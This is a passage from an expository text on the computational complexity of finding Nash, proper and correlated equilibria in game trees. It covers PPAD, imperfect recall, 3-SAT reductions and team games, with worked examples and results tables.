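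If player 2 instead starts with a probability of 7/8 for Bach, player 2 becomes indifferent first, at *t* = 4/5. Player 1 then goes in and chooses Bach with total probability 2/5 and Stravinsky with 1/5, so either concert gives player 2 a payoff of 2/5. Player 2, free to choose either, shifts to Bach, and the path ends where both choose Bach. The method finds only one equilibrium, which depends on the starting point.

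The path cannot branch or return to an earlier corner, and there are finitely many corners, so it must reach *t* = 0. But the number of steps can be exponential, as with other pivoting methods.

### PPAD

No one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game. Complexity theorists classify the problem's difficulty using PPAD (polynomial parity arguments on directed graphs), a class Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1991.

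The problem that defines the class concerns a graph whose nodes are all 2^*n* strings of *n* bits, far too many to list. Given any node, one short program computes the next node and another computes the previous one, if they exist. Each node therefore has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the graph consists of separate paths and loops. Given a node where a path starts, the task is to find another end of a path. One must exist because the path has to stop somewhere, but following it can take about 2^*n* steps.

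A problem is in PPAD if it can be translated into the End-of-the-Line problem in polynomial time. It is PPAD-complete if every problem in PPAD can also be translated into it this way. Pivoting methods fit the definition, with corners as nodes and pivots as arrows. The arrows need a consistent direction. In *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*, von Stengel (2021) shows how to get one for the Lemke–Howson method from the signs of determinants.

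*The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) proved that approximating an equilibrium to within an exponentially small error is PPAD-complete. Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng proved the same for two players, even when the allowed error shrinks only polynomially. A polynomial-time algorithm for two-player games would therefore give one for every problem in PPAD. The problem is probably not NP-hard, though, because NP-hardness would imply that NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

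Accepting a larger error helps only partly. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, showed that for some constant error, finding an approximate equilibrium of a game with *r* rows and *r* columns takes about *r* to the power log *r* time. A known algorithm nearly matches this bound. The result assumes that problems in PPAD can need exponential time.

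Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game that is not zero-sum is PPAD-complete even when the matrix is no larger than the tree. A game with *r* rows and *r* columns is also a tree with *r*² + *r* + 1 nodes, in which player 1 picks a row and player 2 picks a column without seeing the row. Each player has one information set and *r* plans, so the matrix has only *r*² cells. In a tree with many parallel information sets, the matrix is exponentially larger than the tree. The sequence form avoids that growth, but finding an equilibrium is still PPAD-complete.

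| Two-player game | Given as a matrix | Given as a tree, solved through the matrix | Given as a tree, solved through the sequence form |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero-sum | polynomial | exponential | polynomial |
| general payoffs | PPAD-complete | exponentially large input to a PPAD-complete problem | PPAD-complete |

With three or more players, a player's payoff depends on products of several opponents' weights, so the inequalities are no longer linear. The equilibrium probabilities can be irrational even if all payoffs are whole numbers, in which case no algorithm can output them as fractions. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, proved that finding an equilibrium of such a game in tree form is complete for FIXP, a class of problems about fixed points of algebraic functions. The problem is also FIXP-complete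 when the game is given as a matrix, so here too the tree form does not put it in a harder class.

### Equilibria that allow for mistakes

A Nash equilibrium may prescribe poor play in situations that never arise when both players follow it. Miltersen and Sørensen (2007), in *Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees*, illustrate this with a guessing game. Bob hides a penny, and Alice wins it if she guesses which side is up. Before she guesses, Bob may also give her a second penny as a gift. In equilibrium he never does, so the sequence form puts no constraint on her guess after a gift. Gambit returned a solution in which she always guesses heads after a gift, which guarantees her only the gift. Guessing at random would guarantee her 3/2 pennies on average.

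Refinements of Nash equilibrium exclude such solutions by assuming that players make rare mistakes. In a normal-form perfect equilibrium, every plan has at least a tiny positive probability. In a normal-form proper equilibrium, a plan that earns less than another must also be far less likely. In Alice's game only the random guess is proper. Both definitions refer to whole plans, and the proper one ranks all of them by payoff, which seems to require the matrix. However, the algorithm of von Stengel and colleagues finds a normal-form perfect equilibrium from the sequence form if the starting strategies use every choice. For zero-sum trees, Miltersen and Sørensen find a proper equilibrium in polynomial time by solving a series of linear programs, with at most as many rounds as the tree has nodes. The question stayed open for general payoffs until Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues proved, in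 *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (2026), that finding a normal-form proper equilibrium of a two-player tree is PPAD-complete, and so no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. They replaced the usual way of ranking the plans, which is intractable, with one that needs only comparisons between sequences. They also proved that the problem is NP-hard when each player's strategies form an arbitrary polytope, so their result depends on the tree structure. Hou, Cao and Dang independently found a sequence-form definition of the same equilibria in *Characterization and Computation of Normal-Form Proper Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2026).

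### Correlated equilibrium

In all these concepts, players choose their plans independently. In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann proposed in 1974, a mediator draws a pair of plans from a distribution that both players know and tells each player only their own plan. The distribution is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by replacing the recommended plan with another. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the mediator draws the two plans independently.

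For a matrix, this is easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium. Let *μᵢⱼ* be the probability that the mediator recommends row *i* and column *j*. Player 1 has no reason to replace row *i* with row *i*′ if

Σⱼ *μᵢⱼ*(*a*ᵢ′ⱼ − *aᵢⱼ*) ≤ 0

These conditions and their counterparts for player 2 are linear in the unknowns *μᵢⱼ*, because the mediator sets a single probability for each pair, which replaces the product of the two players' probabilities. A linear program can therefore find a correlated equilibrium, or the one with the highest total payoff, in time polynomial in the size of the matrix.

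If the concert game consisted only of the choice between concerts, a mediator could toss a coin and send both players to the same concert. Each would get 3/2 on average, and neither would gain by disobeying. When player 1 can also stay out and get 5/4, going in is still better on average. But a player 1 who receives the plan "go in, Stravinsky" expects only 1 and does better by staying out. The coin toss is therefore not a correlated equilibrium of the whole game. Anagnostides and colleagues use the example to show that backward induction can fail for correlated equilibrium even when the later part of the game is a subtree of its own.

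### Why realization weights no longer suffice

Two mixtures with the same realization weights are interchangeable in a Nash equilibrium, but not when a mediator uses them to recommend plans, because a player can draw conclusions from parts of the recommended plan that never come into play.

Suppose chance picks game X or game Y with equal probability, and both players see which. In game X, player 2 hides a ball in the left or right hand and player 1 guesses where it is. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the guess is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. In game Y, player 1 presses a red or a green button and both players get 0. Player 1 has four plans and player 2 has two.

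One mediator draws the hand, the guess and the colour independently, each with equal probabilities. A second mediator draws the hand and the guess the same way, but chooses red whenever the ball is in the left hand and green whenever it is in the right. Under both mediators, play ends at each of the four leaves of game X with probability 1/8 and at each of the two leaves of game Y with probability 1/4. Each player's own plans also have the same probabilities under both. The table gives the joint probability of each of player 1's plans and each position of the ball.

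| Plan recommended to player 1 | Independent mediator: left, right | Linked mediator: left, right |
|---|---|---|
| guess left, press red | 1/8, 1/8 | 1/4, 0 |
| guess left, press green | 1/8, 1/8 | 0, 1/4 |
| guess right, press red | 1/8, 1/8 | 1/4, 0 |
| guess right, press green | 1/8, 1/8 | 0, 1/4 |

With the linked mediator, player 1 can ignore the recommended guess and instead guess left on red and right on green. This wins every time in game X and raises player 1's average payoff from 0 to 1/2. The linked distribution is therefore not an equilibrium, but the independent one is, even though each leaf has the same probability under both.

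Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, give a formula for what a player gains by replacing plan *i* with plan *i*′. Let *χᵢ*(*z*) be 1 if plan *i* allows leaf *z* and 0 otherwise. For two players,

gain = sum over leaves *z* of [*χ*ᵢ′(*z*) − *χᵢ*(*z*)] × (payoff at *z*) × (probability of the chance moves to *z*) × *Wᵢ*(*z*)

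where *Wᵢ*(*z*) is the probability that the mediator recommends plan *i* to this player and a plan that allows *z* to the opponent. A single list of the opponent's weights is enough for a Nash equilibrium, but here each recommended plan *i* needs its own list. The number of lists is the number of plans, which is the quantity that explodes.

In 2008, Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges proposed a version that avoids this, the extensive-form correlated equilibrium. The mediator reveals the recommended choice for an information set only when the player reaches it. With the linked mediator, a player 1 in game X sees the guess but never the colour, so the recommendation gives nothing away and the distribution is an equilibrium of this kind. Every normal-form correlated equilibrium, in which the mediator recommends whole plans, is also an extensive-form one, but the reverse does not hold.

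### Finding a correlated equilibrium

The table gives the known complexity for game trees with perfect recall. The last column is for deciding whether some equilibrium gives the players a total payoff above a given threshold.

| Equilibrium | Finding any | Reaching a given total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, two players | PPAD-complete | NP-complete |
| extensive-form correlated | polynomial | NP-complete, but polynomial for two players without chance moves |
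| normal-form correlated | in PPAD | EXPTIME-hard with chance moves |

Cheval and colleagues proved the PPAD result for normal-form correlated equilibrium in November 2026. For two players, membership in PPAD already followed because every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium. Their result covers any number of players and gives an exact equilibrium with rational probabilities, even though the Nash equilibria of a three-player game may all be irrational. The proof starts from an approximate Nash equilibrium and turns it into an exact correlated equilibrium.

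1. Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium of a tree is in PPAD, even with an exponentially small error.
2. Each player's strategy can be replaced by an equivalent mixture of few plans, as Koller and Megiddo showed.
3. Drawing these plans independently gives an approximate correlated equilibrium, but with many players the number of combinations can be exponential. The algorithm adds one player at a time and discards surplus combinations without changing any player's gain from any deviation.
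4. A linear program then looks for the probabilities on the remaining combinations that make the largest gain as small as possible. By Cramer's rule, this smallest gain is either 0 or above a known bound. The approximate equilibrium already achieves less than the bound, so the smallest gain is 0 and the linear program finds an exact equilibrium.

If *dᵢ* is the sum of (number of choices − 1) over player *i*'s information sets, the mediator needs at most 1 + Σ *dᵢ*(*dᵢ* + 1) combinations of plans. This is never more than 1 + *N*(*N* − 1) for a tree with *N* leaves. In the delayed-information game with nine moves, the first bound is 36,723 combinations, while the reduced matrix has about two billion cells.

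It is still unknown whether finding a normal-form correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard. Cheval and colleagues prove hardness for two players only when the output is limited to a prescribed number of combinations, such as (*d*₁ + 1)(*d*₂ + 1). Their construction adds a matching game to an ordinary matrix game. The matching game uses up so many of the allowed combinations that the mediator can barely correlate the players' choices in the matrix game. Its recommendations there must therefore be close to a Nash equilibrium. A mediator allowed more combinations could avoid this.

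In *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) identify an obstacle to a general proof of hardness. Any average of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, and the known techniques for proving PPAD-hardness do not work on problems whose solutions have this property. They too list the question as open for game trees. They also show that players who learn from repeated play need exponentially many rounds in the worst case to reach a polynomially small error. For a fixed error, learning methods from 2024 take polynomial time.

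### Finding the best correlated equilibrium

An algorithm can decide in exponential time whether a normal-form correlated equilibrium reaches a given total payoff by building the matrix and solving its linear program. Cheval and colleagues proved in a 2025 paper that this problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. In 2026, Florian Horn strengthened this to EXPTIME-hardness, meaning the problem is at least as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this one has none either. Describing the game more compactly therefore cannot remove the exponential running time.

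The proofs require chance moves. The 2025 paper at first claimed PSPACE-hardness for games without them too, but that claim was withdrawn because of a flaw in the argument. Without chance moves, the problem is known to be NP-hard, even for two players.

In a matrix, the best correlated equilibrium is easy to find and the best Nash equilibrium is hard to find. This order reverses in a tree with many players, where finding the best correlated equilibrium is PSPACE-hard. Deciding whether a Nash equilibrium reaches a given total payoff is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which takes only polynomial memory. The PSPACE-hardness proof also uses a tree of polynomial size in which every optimal correlated equilibrium mixes exponentially many combinations of plans, so a mediator would need exponential time to list them all.

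## Why perfect recall is needed

The polynomial-time results in the earlier sections assume perfect recall. Without it, the sequence form no longer describes what a player can do, and finding the best strategy can be NP-hard even in a one-player game.

### A player who forgets one move

The one-player game from the first section shows the problem. A player chooses L or R, forgets which, and then chooses l or r. The game has four plans, and each leads to its own leaf. Suppose the player tosses a coin before the game and follows (L, l) on heads and (R, r) on tails. The leaves Ll and Rr then have weight 1/2 each, and the other two have weight 0.

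No behaviour strategy can do this. If the player chooses L with probability *p* and l with probability *q*, the leaf Lr has weight *p*(1 − *q*) and the leaf Rl has weight (1 − *p*)*q*. Both weights are 0 only if *p* and *q* are both 0 or both 1, and then play always ends at the same leaf. Kuhn's theorem therefore fails for this player.

The difference affects payoffs once there is an opponent. Suppose player 2 guesses player 1's first choice without seeing either move. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the two moves match (Ll or Rr) and the guess is wrong, and otherwise wins nothing. The coin toss earns player 1 an average of 1/2 whatever player 2 guesses. With a behaviour strategy, player 1 earns an average of *pq* if player 2 guesses R and (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) if player 2 guesses L. The product of these two payoffs is *p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller one is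 at most 1/4.

This game has no equilibrium in behaviour strategies. Whatever probabilities player 2 uses for the guess, one of the plans (L, l) and (R, r) earns player 1 at least 1/2. But if player 1 uses a behaviour strategy, player 2 can always hold player 1's payoff to 1/4 or less, so the two players' strategies can never be best responses to each other. The matrix does have an equilibrium, in which player 1 tosses a coin to choose between the two plans and player 2 tosses a coin to choose the guess.

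The appropriate kind of strategy depends on what information the player can keep during the game. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) argues that mixed strategies conflict with forgetting, because coordinating choices across information sets takes memory. A player who forgets their first move may well also forget the coin flip that selected their plan. Mixed strategies make sense if the player can write the plan down, or if the "player" is two people who agree on a plan beforehand.

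### Where the sequence form breaks

The sequence form's equation for an information set depends on the set's parent sequence. In the forgetting game, the second information set follows L at one node and R at the other, so it has no single parent sequence.

One repair is to write two equations, *x*(Ll) + *x*(Lr) = *x*(L) and *x*(Rl) + *x*(Rr) = *x*(R), but these describe a player who remembers the first move. The other is to give l and r one weight each, with *x*(l) + *x*(r) = 1. The player then behaves the same way at both nodes, but the weight of the leaf Ll is *x*(L) × *x*(l), a product of two unknowns, so the program is no longer linear.

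The first repair is valid if the player can choose a plan at random before the game starts. A plan includes the first move, so a player who follows one can work out that move. Splitting the second information set in two therefore gives the player no new outcomes. A solver can find the weights in the split game and convert them into a mixture of plans for the original game.

This works whenever the player loses information only by forgetting which choice they made at some earlier information set, a condition called A-loss recall. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* describes these as the games that splitting turns into games with perfect recall, and its algorithm finds their mixed equilibria in polynomial time. The split is not allowed for behaviour strategies, because the player has no plan that would reveal the forgotten choice. *Solution Concepts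 in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) shows that computing the best behaviour strategy against a worst-case opponent is NP-hard even under A-loss recall.

### Irrational probabilities

Suppose that in the guessing game Ll now gives player 1 twice the payoff when player 2 guesses wrong. With a behaviour strategy, player 1 can guarantee the smaller of 2*pq* and (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). For any given value of *pq*, (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) is largest when *p* = *q*, so the best strategy has *p* = *q* and 2*p*² = (1 − *p*)². This gives *p* = √2 − 1, about 0.414, which guarantees player 1 a payoff of 6 − 4√2, about 0.343.

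Every payoff is a whole number, but this strategy has irrational probabilities, so no exact solver can return it as fractions. The mixed version has rational probabilities, and guarantees 2/3 by playing (L, l) with probability 1/3 and (R, r) with probability 2/3. Koller and Megiddo had already given a two-player game with irrational optimal probabilities in 1992.

*Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance*, by Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen, gives an example with only one player. The player goes left or right three times, and all the decision nodes are in a single information set, so the player doesn't know how many moves have passed. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) calls this kind of forgetting absentmindedness. The payoff is −2 for three lefts, −1 for three rights, and 0 otherwise. If the player goes left with probability *p* at each move, the expected payoff is −2*p*³ − (1 − *p*)³, which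 is again largest at *p* = √2 − 1, where it is about −0.343.

A plan fixes one choice for the single information set, so it always goes left or always goes right and earns at most −1. Here the behaviour strategy beats every mixture of plans, whereas in the guessing game a mixture of plans beats every behaviour strategy.

### Turning a formula into a game

Koller and Megiddo proved in 1992 that deciding whether a player with imperfect recall can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of variables can be assigned true and false so that every clause in a list has at least one true condition out of three. The following version uses one player, a chance move, and a formula with four variables and four clauses.

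| Clause | Conditions | Questions to the player, in order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* true, *b* true, or *c* true | *a*, *b*, *c* |
| 2 | *a* false, *b* true, or *d* true | *a*, *b*, *d* |
| 3 | *a* true, *b* false, or *d* false | *a*, *b*, *d* |
| 4 | *a* false, *c* false, or *d* false | *a*, *c*, *d* |

1. Chance picks one of the four clauses, each with probability 1/4, and the player does not see which.
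2. The player chooses true or false for each variable in the clause, one at a time.
3. All questions about the same variable belong to one information set. The player sees only the name of the variable and remembers neither the earlier questions nor the answers.
4. The player earns 1 if the answers satisfy the clause, and 0 otherwise.

The player has four information sets, so a plan assigns true or false to each of the four variables. Its expected payoff is the share of clauses it satisfies. Answering "true" every time fails clause 4 and earns 3/4. Answering "true" for *a* and *b* and "false" for *c* and *d* satisfies every clause and earns 1. For any formula of this type, some plan earns 1 exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment.

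Randomising does not help. Each variable comes up at most once on any path, so if the other probabilities stay fixed, the payoff is linear in the probability of answering "true" for that variable. Moving this probability to 0 or 1, whichever is better, never lowers the payoff. Doing this one variable at a time turns any behaviour strategy into a plan that is at least as good.

With *m* clauses, the tree has only 15*m* + 1 nodes, or 61 here. An algorithm that solved all such games in time polynomial in the size of the tree would therefore solve 3-SAT, and so every problem in NP, in polynomial time.

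A player who saw the clause and remembered everything would find the game trivial, since each clause is easy to satisfy on its own. The game is hard because the same answer has to work for several clauses. The player forgets more than their own moves. When asked about *c*, they no longer know whether they were asked about *b* first, even though knowing this would reveal which clause chance picked. The game therefore does not have A-loss recall.

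The one-decision card game with 50 cards also has an exponential number of plans, but the sequence form avoids them. The formula game has 2^n plans for n variables, and no polynomial-time rewriting will make it easy to solve unless P equals NP.

Hansen and colleagues show that even the chance move is unnecessary. In their version the player picks the clause through left-or-right choices that all belong to one information set. Each pair of choices gives one binary digit, 0 for left then right and 1 for right then left. If both choices in a pair are the same, the game ends with payoff 0. The digits 0 and 1 each have probability *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of going left, and this is at most 1/4. With four clauses the player needs two digits, so each clause comes up with probability at most 1/16. The player can earn 1/4 on average if and only if the formula has a satisfying assignment.

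### Rewriting the game

Some games with imperfect recall are easier to solve than they appear. *Simplifying Imperfect Recall Games* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2025) describes a game that Alice and Bob play as a team. Chance rolls a three-sided die numbered 0, 1 and 2, and each player then chooses heads or tails. The team wins 1 if their choices match when the roll is 0 or 2, or differ when it is 1. Alice learns only whether the roll was 2, and Bob learns nothing about it.

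If one player makes both moves, that player knows something about the die at Alice's turn and forgets it at Bob's, which breaks A-loss recall. But Bob sees nothing, so he can move before the roll instead. At Alice's turn, the combined player has then forgotten only the choice made for Bob, and A-loss recall holds. Every leaf still depends on the same choices, so the payoffs do not change. Gimbert and colleagues give an algorithm that finds such a reordering, or determines that none exists, in time linear in the size of the tree.

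Reordering fails if Bob sees Alice's choice but not the die. The team can instead fix Bob's replies to heads and to tails before making Alice's choice. After merging rolls 0 and 1, which Alice cannot tell apart, the original tree has 8 leaves and the rewritten tree has 16. Each original leaf depends on only one of Bob's replies, so it corresponds to two new leaves. With a larger die, the rewritten tree's size is at most about the square of the original's.

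The same idea works for every game without absentmindedness. The player goes through all their information sets one after another and makes a choice at each without remembering earlier choices. The resulting tree has A-loss recall and one leaf for each full plan, so in the worst case it reproduces the list of rows in the normal form. A cleverer rewriting can be much smaller, but Gimbert and colleagues construct games of size proportional to *n*² for which every A-loss version has size at least of order 2^*n*. An algorithm can solve the rewritten one-player game in time polynomial in the size of the larger tree, but not necessarily in the size of the original game.

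### Teams that cannot talk

Partners in bridge hold separate hands and may not discuss them during play. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) uses bridge as its main motivation, because a team with a shared payoff is equivalent to one forgetful player. At each partner's turn, this player knows that partner's cards and has forgotten the other's. In a mixed strategy, the partners randomly draw a joint plan before the game, while in a behaviour strategy each partner randomises privately.

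*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* gives an example of how shared randomness can help a team. Chance picks 0 or 1 and shows it to the first partner, who publicly announces a digit. The second partner and an opponent then each guess the original digit. The team wins 1 if the partner is right and the opponent is wrong, and otherwise loses 1. If the partners randomise independently, the team can guarantee an average of only −1/2. If they secretly toss a coin together beforehand, the first partner can tell the truth on heads and lie on tails, so the second partner is always right, the opponent is right half the time, and the team averages 0.

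To compute such strategies, the same paper introduces a coordinator who knows only what both partners know. The coordinator cannot see the cards, so each instruction to the acting partner covers every hand they might hold, for example "bet with a king, check with anything else". The coordinator never forgets anything, so methods for games with perfect recall apply. But with eight possible cards and two actions, there are 2^8 = 256 possible instructions for a single move. As in the normal form, the numbers of choices at different information sets multiply, but only across information sets that the coordinator cannot tell apart.

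The information complexity *k* measures how much one partner can know that the other doesn't. It is 1 for a team whose members always have the same information, and twice the number of cards in Kuhn poker with two partners. The coordinator's game tree can be enormous, but the coordinator faces the same possible situations at many of its positions. Merging those positions gives a graph with at most *N*(*b* + 1)^(*k*+1) edges, where *N* is the number of nodes in the original tree and *b* is the largest number of choices at any node.

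The table shows games in which two partners play against one opponent. The times cover building the graph and computing an equilibrium to within an error of 10^−4. The last column gives the time for column generation, which, like double oracle, adds whole plans one at a time.

| Game | Nodes in the tree | *k* | Nodes in the coordinator's tree | Edges in the team's graph | Time, graph | Time, adding plans |
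|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 4 cards | 601 | 8 | 45,049 | 6,711 | 0.01 s | 0.02 s |
| Kuhn poker, 8 cards | 8,401 | 16 | 617,929,873 | 15,564,765 | 98 s | 0.3 s |
| Kuhn poker, 12 cards | 33,001 | 24 | – | – | out of memory | 1.4 s |
| Leduc poker, up to five bets per round | 1,299,005 | 4 | 178,141,285 | 4,183,685 | 43 s | over 6 hours |

The graph method solves Leduc poker but runs out of memory on 12-card Kuhn poker, even though the Leduc tree is about 39 times as large. The resources it needs depend far more on *k* than on the size of the tree. Some exponential dependence on *k* is probably unavoidable. If 3-SAT needs exponential time, as most complexity theorists believe, no algorithm can solve even one-player games of this kind in time 2^(*o*(*k*)) times a polynomial in the size of the tree.

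Deciding whether a team can guarantee a given payoff against a single opponent with perfect recall is NP-complete, whether or not the team's members share a random draw. When two teams face each other and each can use shared draws, the problem is complete for Δ₂ᴾ, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it gets instant answers to NP questions. The proof uses the same best-response test as Koller and Megiddo's 1992 algorithm. Finding a forgetful opponent's best response is NP-hard, which is why the algorithm needs the instant answers. If members can only randomise privately, the two-team problem is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class that contains Δ₂ᴾ and is probably larger.
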